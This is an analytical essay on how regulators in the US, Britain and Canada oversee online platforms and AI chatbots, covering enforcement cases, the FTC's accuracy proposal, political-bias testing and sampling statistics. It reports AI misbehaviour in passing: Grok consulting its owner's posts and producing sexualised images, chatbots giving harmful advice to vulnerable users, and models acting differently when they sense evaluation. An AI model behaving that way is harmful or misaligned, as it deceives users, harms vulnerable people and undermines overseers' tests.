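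The FCC said it had considered the comments' arguments, not their number, which is the right approach. Even so, it had let strangers put millions of people's names to opinions they didn't hold and made the genuine comments harder to find. It could have emailed each commenter a link to confirm their comment. That would have put off some real commenters and wouldn't have stopped a forger with plenty of email addresses, but it would have made forgery harder.

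A state prosecutor, not the FCC, exposed the fake comments filed under stolen names. In 2017 Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, had complained that the agency ignored his repeated requests for records. Schneier on Security's *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming* argued in 2021 that investigators had caught the fakes because they were crude. A language model can now write a different, plausible comment for every stolen name, so a search for repeated wording will catch far fewer of them.

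### Ofcom's early start

The British government chose Ofcom to regulate online safety in 2020, three years before Parliament passed the law, and let it pay for its preparations from radio spectrum licence fees. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) that Ofcom had 346 people working on online safety by March 2023, compared with a total staff of just under 960 three years earlier. Ofcom expected to need more than 450 people for this work, and to have spent £169 million on it by spring 2025.

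Ofcom recruited from Google and Meta, as well as from the National Crime Agency and children's charities. Someone who has worked on Meta's systems knows what to ask Meta for, but a regulator that hires such people has to watch for conflicts of interest when staff move between it and the companies it regulates. Unusually, the larger companies complained to the auditors that Ofcom's staff greatly outnumbered their own compliance teams.

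Ofcom also had some experience from regulating video-sharing platforms based in Britain since 2020. That work taught it that the platforms' figures had gaps, and that it needed a dedicated team to deal with the companies. By April 2023 it had finished 24 research projects and had another 90 planned or under way. In one, it worked with six companies to understand how they moderated content and measured harm. It has since published technical papers on subjects such as "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model produce harmful material.

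The auditors thought Ofcom had made a good start, but the law would cover more than 100,000 services, most of them abroad. Ofcom planned to supervise about 20 of the largest and riskiest individually and to monitor the rest with automated tools. Such tools can spot a service that is gaining users quickly, but a small forum whose members start encouraging each other to commit suicide will be harder to spot, since it may not grow at all.

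Consultants had also told the government that it lacked a robust baseline for measuring the law's effects. Ofcom began its before-and-after survey of children only in March 2025, four months before the child-safety duties took effect. An earlier start would have shown whether exposure to harmful content was already rising or falling.

### Getting at the data

The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand documents and data, interview staff, enter premises and watch remotely while a company demonstrates its algorithms. Ofcom can also order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company must pay. A company that withholds information or gives false answers risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and in some cases its managers can be prosecuted.

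A case under the older rules for video platforms shows why Ofcom needs to be able to check the information companies give it. In 2023 it asked TikTok how many families used its parental controls. TikTok supplied figures, admitted three months later that they were wrong, and took until the following March to correct them. Ofcom had to leave the figures out of a report on child safety and fined the company £1.875 million.

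The other case concerned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. Its software estimated a user's age from a photograph and asked for more proof from anyone who seemed younger than a set threshold. The company told Ofcom that the threshold was 23, but it was 20. Suppose the software's estimates for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve centred on 17, with a standard deviation of three years. About 16 per cent of these teenagers would pass a threshold of 20, but only about 2 per cent would pass a threshold of 23.

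The software's supplier found the error, and in March 2025 Ofcom fined the owner of OnlyFans £1.05 million for giving it inaccurate answers. Ofcom might have found the error itself by testing the system on a few hundred volunteers whose ages it knew. An accurate answer to an information demand would still have been quicker and cheaper than testing.

### Complaints about speed

Critics in 2025 and 2026 mostly accused Ofcom of being slow, not ignorant. The first duties under the Act became enforceable in March 2025, 17 months after it became law. That November the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was deeply disappointed by delays to other parts of the Act. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures began as a consultation on 30 June 2025. Ofcom announced stronger rules on child sexual abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse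 material online* (2026) on 16 November 2026, 16 and a half months later.

Hiring more engineers would not have removed most of this delay. Parliament required Ofcom to consult widely, and the National Audit Office counted more than 40 codes, registers and other documents that Ofcom had to produce. Parliament allowed 18 months for the main codes, and Ofcom published those for children just inside that limit. If Ofcom had skipped the consultations, companies could have asked a court to throw out the rules. Ofcom can be quick when it isn't writing rules. For example, it opened its investigation into X over images made by the chatbot Grok a week after first contacting the company. Still, a company can change its app's recommendations several times while Ofcom is consulting on one measure.

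Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Ofcom got the staff it wanted. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025) gives 189 posts in Ofcom's Online Safety Group in 2023/24. That figure excludes online safety staff in other groups, such as legal, enforcement and research, so it does not show a fall from 346. The same answer puts the online safety allocation at £72.6 million, somewhat above the £66 million Ofcom had provisionally estimated for 2024–25.

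### The CRTC and streaming

In April 2023 Canada's Parliament passed the Online Streaming Act, which brought services such as Netflix and Spotify under broadcasting law. The CRTC's experience with radio only partly prepares it to regulate them. Its staff can check whether a station plays enough Canadian songs by going through a log of its broadcasts, and they can count the Canadian films in Netflix's catalogue. But Netflix arranges its home screen differently for each household, so only the company knows how often it shows those films to subscribers.

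The CRTC can tell a streaming service to make Canadian programmes easier to find, but the Act forbids it to require the use of "a specific computer algorithm or source code" to rank them. That seems a reasonable limit, because a regulator that wrote the ranking code would be choosing what people watch. The CRTC therefore has to judge results, so it needs good data and people who can analyse it. It can order services to provide information, including audience figures.

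The evidence on whether the CRTC has technical specialists is indirect. The long hold on radio complaints suggests that the commission had too few people for its new duties, or at least that it put streaming first. It doesn't show that the staff lacked technical knowledge. After a network failure at the telephone company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers in July 2022, the CRTC hired specialists from a consultancy, Xona Partners. They traced the failure to a filter that Rogers staff had removed while reconfiguring the network. The CRTC published a summary of their findings two years after the failure.

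Consultants suit a rare engineering problem with a fixed cause. They are less suited to studying streaming services, because a service can change its rankings every week and a report on those rankings soon goes out of date. The CRTC needs permanent staff and a regular supply of data for that work.

### Skills, data or legal power

When people say that a regulator lacks capacity, they may mean that it lacks skills, data or legal power. These gaps look different from outside and need different remedies:

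| Missing | What outsiders see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | The regulator has the evidence but misreads it, or has to withdraw a technical claim | Specialists, with enough standing to contradict their superiors |
| Data | Its findings rest on surveys and on company figures that later turn out to be wrong | Power to demand records and run tests, with penalties for false answers |
| Legal power | It describes a problem well but can only make suggestions, or companies ignore its orders | New legislation, or help from other countries' authorities |

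The FCC reported a cyberattack that never happened because it lacked the skills to interpret its own logs, which it needed no new law to read. Ofcom lacked accurate data when TikTok gave it wrong figures. With 4chan, Ofcom reached the limits of its legal power, a problem that hiring more data scientists would not have solved. In October 2025 it fined the website £20,000 for ignoring a demand for information, but 4chan has no British office, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

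When Congress asked the FCC in 2019 how accurate the television ratings were, the agency gave no answer and suggested that the industry's board consider random audits. The FCC could have answered the question without any authority to set ratings. Anyone can record television, so it could have paid people to watch a few hundred programmes and rate them without seeing the networks' ratings. Trade groups argue that the FCC's authority to set ratings lapsed in 1998, but the agency would have needed new powers only to make the networks change their ratings.

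One way to tell the gaps apart is to check where the missing answer is. If it is in the regulator's own files, the regulator needs people who can find it. If only a company has it, the regulator needs access. If the regulator already knows the answer and still can't act, it needs a new law. Outsiders should check this themselves, because an agency would much rather request new powers than admit that its staff didn't read the logs it already had.

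## What the law now asks regulators to judge in AI systems

Broadcasting regulators spent decades working out what "patently offensive" and "generally accepted standards" meant in particular cases. Officials now have to interpret new phrases for AI, such as "ideological neutrality" and "suppression of accuracy", with almost no past rulings to guide them.

### Neutral AI for the US government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers only federal agencies' purchases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the order, Trump complained that one model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when people asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini had done this in early 2024, and Google apologised and temporarily stopped it from generating pictures of people.

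That December, the White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out two requirements. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had to review existing contracts and had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, according to Government Executive (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its purchasing staff in May.

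The principles can conflict. Suppose an official at the housing department asks a chatbot why Black families own less property than white ones. A truthful answer would mention that federal agencies in the 1930s marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. If the chatbot calls this "systemic racism", someone has to decide whether the phrase is a fair summary of the history or a dogma. The executive order encourages the second reading, because its list of objectionable ideas includes systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". The list includes no comparable ideas from the right, so a buyer who applied the order literally would check only for left-wing slant.

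Still, the government is a customer here and may choose what it buys. Even the civil liberties groups that oppose the administration's wider plans accept that it can probably decide what its own chatbots should be like. The order also lets suppliers meet part of the requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A company could write a separate prompt for federal users without changing the chatbot for everyone else.

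### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has proposed a policy that would affect the chatbots everyone uses. Section 5 of its founding Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a second executive order, issued in December 2025, the president told the FTC to explain when state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs conflict with that ban. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote in which no Democrat took part.

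PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lays out the argument that a company deceives consumers if it secretly trains its AI model to put some other aim ahead of accuracy. Since 1984 the FTC has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. AI companies advertise their products as designed to give the best answer they can. A secret aim makes that advertising misleading, and people may then rely on a bad answer about their health or money. Ordinary mistakes don't count, because the company was trying to get the answer right. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts without telling anyone.

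A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but one line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

This theory is reasonable when ideology isn't involved. If a bank paid a developer to make its chatbot recommend the bank's mortgages, and the developer kept advertising the chatbot's advice as impartial, few people would object to the FTC bringing a case. The FTC could prove it from the contract, without deciding which mortgage was best. In principle it could prove an ideological case the same way, using internal messages that showed engineers overrode an answer they knew to be true.

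The evidence about consumers is thinner. The FTC cited a Forbes column reporting that more than 90 per cent of users don't check AI answers any further. That shows that people rely on the answers, but the FTC offered no survey of what they think the developer was aiming for. It inferred the public's expectations without asking, as the FCC did with its average viewer. A court in Georgia had already taken a different view of chatbot users. In May 2025 it rejected a radio host's libel claim over a false accusation by ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who read the accusation could not reasonably have taken it as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors. But a warning about errors doesn't tell users that a developer has tilted the answers on purpose, so the FTC could accept that ruling and keep its theory.

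The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, thought the proposal should go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls it "an important step" and asks the FTC to make chatbots disclose when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. Models often cite these outlets because they publish a great deal and charge nothing. Users might well want this disclosure, but it fits the FTC's theory badly because the developer usually has not steered the model's answers.

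### Colorado's law

The proposal's main example is a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not treat people unfairly in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. The FTC argued that a company might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for uneven results between groups, and that it would be deceiving its customers if it did so without telling them.

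Suppose an employer's software recommends 50 per cent of the men who apply for a job and 40 per cent of the women, and the supplier adjusts it to recommend 45 per cent of each to stay within the law. On the FTC's account, the adjustment makes the software less accurate. Whether it does depends on what the software is supposed to predict. If the supplier trained it on old ratings by managers who underrated women, the original version predicts those ratings well but is a poor guide to how well women do the job, and the adjusted version may pick better employees. If the ratings were fair, the FTC's claim is reasonable. The recommendation rates alone don't show whether the ratings were fair.

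The FTC also maintains that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. A court would usually ask whether a company could obey both, or whether the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The FTC's own offer of disclosure weakens this argument, since the supplier could obey both laws by making the adjustment Colorado wants and telling its customers. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that obeying a consumer protection law is not deception, and that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws but has not done so. In EPIC's view, the FTC was trying to get by policy statement what the administration could not get by legislation. That seems right as a matter of law, because a policy statement tells companies how an agency reads a statute, and a court can read the statute differently.

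By July, Colorado had already replaced the law the FTC was objecting to. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The legislature then repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, and replaced it with rules on disclosure and consumers' rights that take effect in January 2027. The FTC said in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", but a law that mostly requires companies to disclose more seems unlikely to force them to deceive anyone.

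### Who objected

Opposition came from both the left and the right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a long objection with two other organisations, arguing that there is no neutral model for a developer to distort (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a model is barely usable, so developers train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Because those judgements contain values, a regulator who orders a company to remove a model's ideology is ordering it to adopt a different one.

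That is true of a model's behaviour as a whole, but it proves less than the groups suggest. As they concede, some questions have right answers, and a developer who knowingly trains a model to give a wrong one has distorted something. Their better argument is about which distortions the FTC picked. The FTC warns about "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", phrases that belong to one side of American politics. A good example from the other side was available. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison and others noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok, when asked about Israel and the Palestinians, searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI soon changed its instructions. A developer that advertises its chatbot as "truth-seeking" while the chatbot looks up its owner's opinions fits the FTC's theory very well. The FTC quoted that advertising, but only to show what consumers had been led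 to expect.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the administration that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem. Adam Thierer, who had examined the FCC's complaint totals twenty years earlier, co-wrote its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026), which nevertheless argues that the FTC is repeating Colorado's mistake. To enforce the policy, officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its model's output and decide whether they matched closely enough. Purnell and Thierer ask whether a video game maker would have to declare its politics too, and expect later administrations to turn the power against other opinions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group, also objected on free-speech grounds, and TechFreedom (2026) argued that the FTC's power extends only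 to commercial speech.

In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny" and that Congress cut back its powers. That proposal at least concerned advertisements, whereas the new one starts from an advertisement and ends up regulating the opinions in the product's output.

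The groups with EFF would have companies publish facts about their systems rather than announce that they prefer ideology to truth. A company could release its system prompt, which already exists, or a short technical description of the model. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants wanted at least some openness about system prompts. Requiring these disclosures would be much easier to defend in court than requiring the announcement, but it would miss a lot, because the values a model picks up in training don't appear in its prompt. A published prompt would have exposed an instruction to consult Musk, but it wouldn't show that most of the people who rated a model's answers shared one view of abortion.

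Nearly every developer trains its models to avoid some answers for safety. The FTC's proposal does not define where this ends and ideological steering begins, which is the hardest distinction to make. As EFF noted in a later post, the agency concedes that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The Second Circuit struck down the FCC's indecency policy in 2010 for much the same lack of clarity.

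The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. At the end of August, its official record still described it as proposed and gave no effective date. Even a final version would create no new legal duty, but it could still serve as a warning. A company might retrain its model to avoid a case, and nobody outside the company would be able to see or challenge the change.

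### The job given to the FCC

The December 2025 order also told the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The standard would override conflicting state laws. The FCC was to start only after the Commerce Department had listed the state laws the administration found too burdensome, and it could decide against a standard.

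The idea was not entirely new to the agency. In December 2025, EPIC and two other groups had filed objections to what they saw as an FCC attempt to override state AI policy, in a proceeding about building wired networks. The odd setting reflects the FCC's main difficulty, which is legal authority. Congress gave it power over communication by wire and radio, and an executive order can't add to that. Chatbots reach their users over the internet, but so do banks, and that doesn't let the FCC write disclosure rules for mortgages. If the FCC did find the authority, it would be far better suited to requiring developers to publish the same test results in the same format than to judging whether a chatbot's answers were ideological.

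### Which chatbots British law covers

Britain has gone at this from the side of harm, and its Online Safety Act requires no chatbot to be politically neutral. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines before most people had used a chatbot, so its coverage depends on how a chatbot works. Ofcom explained the position in an open letter to companies in November 2024:

| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act |
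|---|---|
| Lets users share its answers, or chatbots they have made, with other users | Covered, like social media |
| Searches several websites or databases to answer | Covered, like a search engine |
| Can generate pornography | The provider must keep children out with age checks |
| Only talks privately to one user, and does none of these things | Not covered |

The results are rather arbitrary. A fifteen-year-old who asks for advice on eating 500 calories a day could get the same dangerous reply from two chatbots, and the Act would apply only to the one that had looked up its answer online. Britain's ban on politicians presenting the news had a similar flaw, because it depended on the type of programme.

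Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress them, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. On 12 January Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images and taken them down quickly. Ofcom could investigate X because it is a social network. But in February it said that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate the making of illegal images on Grok's own app and website. There, it could only look at whether xAI was keeping children away from pornography.

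Few people defend such pictures, so the case requires less judgement from Ofcom than Piers Morgan's remarks about the Duchess of Sussex did. Some images are still borderline. Many of the requests were for women in bikinis, and English law on intimate images makes allowances for what people ordinarily wear in public, so an image's legality can depend on the cut or transparency of the generated clothing.

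In February 2026 the government said it would close the gap by amending a crime bill then before Parliament to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. It also promised to consult on restricting children's use of chatbots. The illegal-content duties are the easier part to apply, because Parliament has already decided what is illegal. For instance, encouraging someone to kill themselves is a crime, so Ofcom would not need to decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

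But much of what worries parents is legal. A companion chatbot, which plays a friend or romantic partner, might tell a lonely thirteen-year-old that it misses her whenever she logs off. Each message may be unobjectionable on its own, and the girl may say the chatbot makes her feel better. Ofcom counts the children who use chatbots, but that count doesn't measure how many depend on one. To call the chatbot harmful, a regulator would have to compare how the girl is doing with how she would have done without it. The regulator would also need some idea of how much time a child should spend with human friends, which people disagree about at least as much as they do about swearing.

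### Canada's proposals

Canada tried to answer some of these questions in two bills, but both died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. One of them, the Online Harms Act, would have made social media companies reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of content, including content that bullies children, pushes them towards self-harm or foments hatred. It said content does not foment hatred merely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". That would have settled by statute a distinction the CRTC struggled with in its ruling on Vallières's book title. The bill covered services whose main purpose is to let users communicate with each other, so it would not have covered a private chatbot, for the same reason the British Act doesn't.

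The other bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have applied to AI systems directly. It defined "biased output" as content, a decision or a prediction that treats people worse, without justification, on grounds such as race or sex. Applying that definition would have depended mostly on what counted as justification. If an insurer's model sets higher car insurance premiums for young men, it treats them worse because of their age and sex. Whether their accident record justifies the higher premiums is the kind of question on which Colorado and the FTC disagreed.

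Neither bill would have given the work to the CRTC. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced the first, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater. Under the second, the industry minister could have appointed one of the department's own officials as AI and Data Commissioner. A new body avoids adding to the CRTC's backlog, but it starts without forty years of rulings and dissents about offensive words. The commissioner was the weaker design because an official who works for the minister in charge of promoting the AI industry has less protection from pressure than even an FCC commissioner.

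Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, at first wanted to put less emphasis on regulation. Then in February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa after it emerged that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year over violent conversations but had not told the police. The government was already preparing an online harms bill. A regulator setting a rule for such cases would have to weigh lives against privacy. If companies had to report every violent conversation, most reports would be about people writing fiction or unhappy people with nowhere else to say what they feel, but a rule limited to specific plans might miss the next attacker.

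### Broadcaster, carrier or neither

The choice of regulator depends partly on what people think a chatbot is. A chatbot writes its own words, so it isn't much like a telephone company, which has to carry its customers' words without interfering. American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. In 2023, during a Supreme Court hearing about that protection, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not cover an AI that composes poems or polemics. His remark was tentative and the Court didn't decide the point, but an AI's poem is hard to treat as somebody else's content because no other person wrote it.

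A chatbot resembles a broadcaster in that one company shapes what millions of people hear. If a developer adjusts how its model describes a political party, the change reaches more people than most television programmes do. But a broadcaster chooses each programme, while a chatbot gives a different answer to each person who asks, and the developer doesn't see that answer before the user does. Canada's Broadcasting Act fits chatbots poorly because it covers programmes sent out for the public to receive, and it doesn't count anything that is mostly text as a programme.

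It seems best to hold developers responsible for a chatbot's general behaviour, which they control through training and instructions, rather than regulate chatbots like broadcasters or telecom carriers. This favours rules about how often a model does something over rules about single answers. A station that airs a racist joke has made a decision that a regulator can examine, but a single bad answer from a chatbot might be a fluke or might happen every tenth time. The exception is an answer so dangerous that the developer should have prevented it altogether, such as instructions for suicide given to a child.

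### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

In the United States, regulation of any kind may depend on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces. EFF and the groups that joined it consider it settled that the amendment does. They cite rulings that protected computer code and video games, which respond to the player. They also cite a 2014 case in which democracy activists sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their writings out of its results. A federal judge in New York dismissed the suit because choosing results is a form of editorial judgement. They also rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to show.

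None of these cases was about a chatbot, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, raised a question about AI. She asked what would happen if a company's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to determine which posts were hateful. It wasn't clear to her that a human being with free-speech rights would have made that choice. Her question applies more strongly to a chatbot, which makes such choices in every sentence.

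The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a character on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected the character's words. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

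The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which may matter more than who the speaker is. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and didn't need to decide whether the foreign governments that sent the material had any. By that reasoning, an adult who wants a chatbot's opinion on abortion has a right to hear it even if neither the chatbot nor its developer has a right to give it.

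If American courts accept this, a regulator that wants to restrict answers because of the views in them will need the kind of evidence California lacked when it tried to ban the sale of violent games to children. If they follow Conway's first instinct and treat a chatbot as a product, a regulator could require safety features much as it does for cars. Courts may well do both, applying product law to a companion chatbot that keeps a suicidal boy talking at night and the First Amendment to its views on tax. The FTC's proposal would then have to survive First Amendment review, because it is mostly aimed at views.

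## Testing an AI system by these methods

Before a court can decide whether a regulator may restrict a chatbot's answers, somebody has to find out what the chatbot tells people. Suppose a regulator receives two complaints about the same chatbot. A man says it favours the left on immigration, and a mother says it gave her daughter, who has an eating disorder, tips on eating less. The regulator can't settle either complaint by checking a shared recording, because the chatbot answered the man and the girl privately. It might also answer differently if they asked again, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone investigates.

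### The developer's own rules

A regulator needs to define slant before testing for it. The political scientist Andrew Hall complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration had demanded AI free of ideological bias without saying how to define or measure that bias, which left technology executives to decide.

Executives at AI companies have published some of their decisions in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which are the closest things AI has to a broadcaster's code. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and should prefer neutral words to loaded ones. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turns a principle from the Model Spec into five faults: dismissing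 the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side of a contested question, and refusing to answer without good reason. Most of these faults are easier to recognise than "patently offensive" material.

The codes have become less specific, though. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, and kept firm rules only for some high-stakes matters. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including "human agency" and "care", and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that better models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The FCC made a similar change in 1987, when it gave up its list of seven words. A regulator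 can check whether a chatbot volunteered an opinion, but it would struggle to prove that one showed too little care. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal refused to let the CRTC punish Radio-Canada for failing to meet similarly broad aims.

Developers also have more freedom than Canadian broadcasters, who wrote their own code but needed the CRTC to approve it. A developer can change its rules at any time. Anthropic's standards on politics don't bind businesses that build products on Claude, so a campaign group could use it to run a partisan chatbot.

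A regulator could reasonably hold a developer to the specific promises in force when its chatbot gave an answer, and demand the test results behind any claim to have kept them. The FTC's proposal would go further and treat some secret departures from accuracy as deception. But if a regulator enforces only voluntary promises, developers can reduce their legal risk by promising less. To prevent this, the law would have to require every developer to explain, in terms specific enough to test, how its chatbot should handle contested political questions and users who seem to be in danger.

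### How many answers to sample

Suppose the chatbot makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 answers. A tester who reads 1,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing the mistake, the chance that *n* independent answers contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, that figure has to fall to 5 per cent, which happens when *n* is about 3/*p*:

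| How often the mistake occurs | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Mistakes a day at a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 1,000 |

A mistake that a careful tester could easily miss can therefore happen 100,000 times a day. Finding one example also gives the regulator little idea of how common the mistake is. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the regulator would need to find about 96 examples, which means reading nearly a million answers.

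The 30,000 answers also have to be independent. If testers ask 100 questions 300 times each, the answers to any one question will resemble each other. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the sample is about as informative as 970 independent answers.

OpenAI applied its bias test to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all answers showed any sign of political bias. At a billion answers a day, that could still mean nearly 100,000 biased ones. The figure also covers all answers, including those about recipes and homework. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, the same result would allow for bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. A regulator should ask for the rate among political answers alone.

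Investigating the mother's complaint requires a more targeted sample. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone with an eating disorder, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of those. A random sample would need about 300,000 conversations for a good chance of including at least one dangerous reply, but testers posing as people with an eating disorder would need only about 300.

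But the testers may not behave like real patients, and the chatbot may not respond to them as it would to real ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour. A radio regulator doesn't have this problem because it hears the same broadcast as everyone else.

The regulator therefore needs some evidence from real conversations, but these are private. It could have the developer run the regulator's grading instructions on stored conversations and report only the totals, much as OpenAI did with its own test. To check the totals, the regulator could secretly plant conversations with known faults and see whether the developer's count included them.

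### Who rates the answers

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and asked them to judge the slant. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. They judged that one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

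When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the models gave more ambivalent answers, people rated them as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. This is useful evidence about what users want, but a more ambivalent answer isn't always better. An answer can also look slanted because it states a fact that one party dislikes.

The developers used AI models as raters instead. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. Its model GPT-5 then rated each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 was very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

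Anthropic used a version of the test in which the political sides swap places. It gave each model 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97 per cent, Grok 4 got 96, two Claude models got 95 and 94, GPT-5 got 89 and Meta's Llama 4 got 66.

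| | Who rated | What counted as neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of users | 10,007 Americans | An answer that seems to favour neither side | Nearly all models lean left, OpenAI's the most |
| OpenAI's test | GPT-5 | An answer without the five faults | GPT-5 models nearly objective, except on angry questions |
| Anthropic's test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Equal help for opposing requests | Four models at 94 to 97 per cent, two lower |

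These results can all be correct, because the survey came out before GPT-5 and measured something different. A chatbot could pass Anthropic's test by writing equally good speeches for both parties, and still fail the survey by sounding like a Democrat when someone asks a plain question about immigration. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes another measure, which compares a model's opinions with public opinion. A chatbot that never gave an opinion would be hard to score this way, though many people would call it neutral.

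Models are much cheaper than human raters and more consistent. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. But two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Disagreement among people may also be what the regulator most needs to know about. If Republicans think an answer is unfair and Democrats don't, a single grade hides the split, just as Ofcom's "moderate" rating hid disagreements about *murtad*.

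The graders sometimes disagreed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the biggest gap was over Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked. Before it starts grading, a regulator should decide whether its standard counts such a failure as bias.

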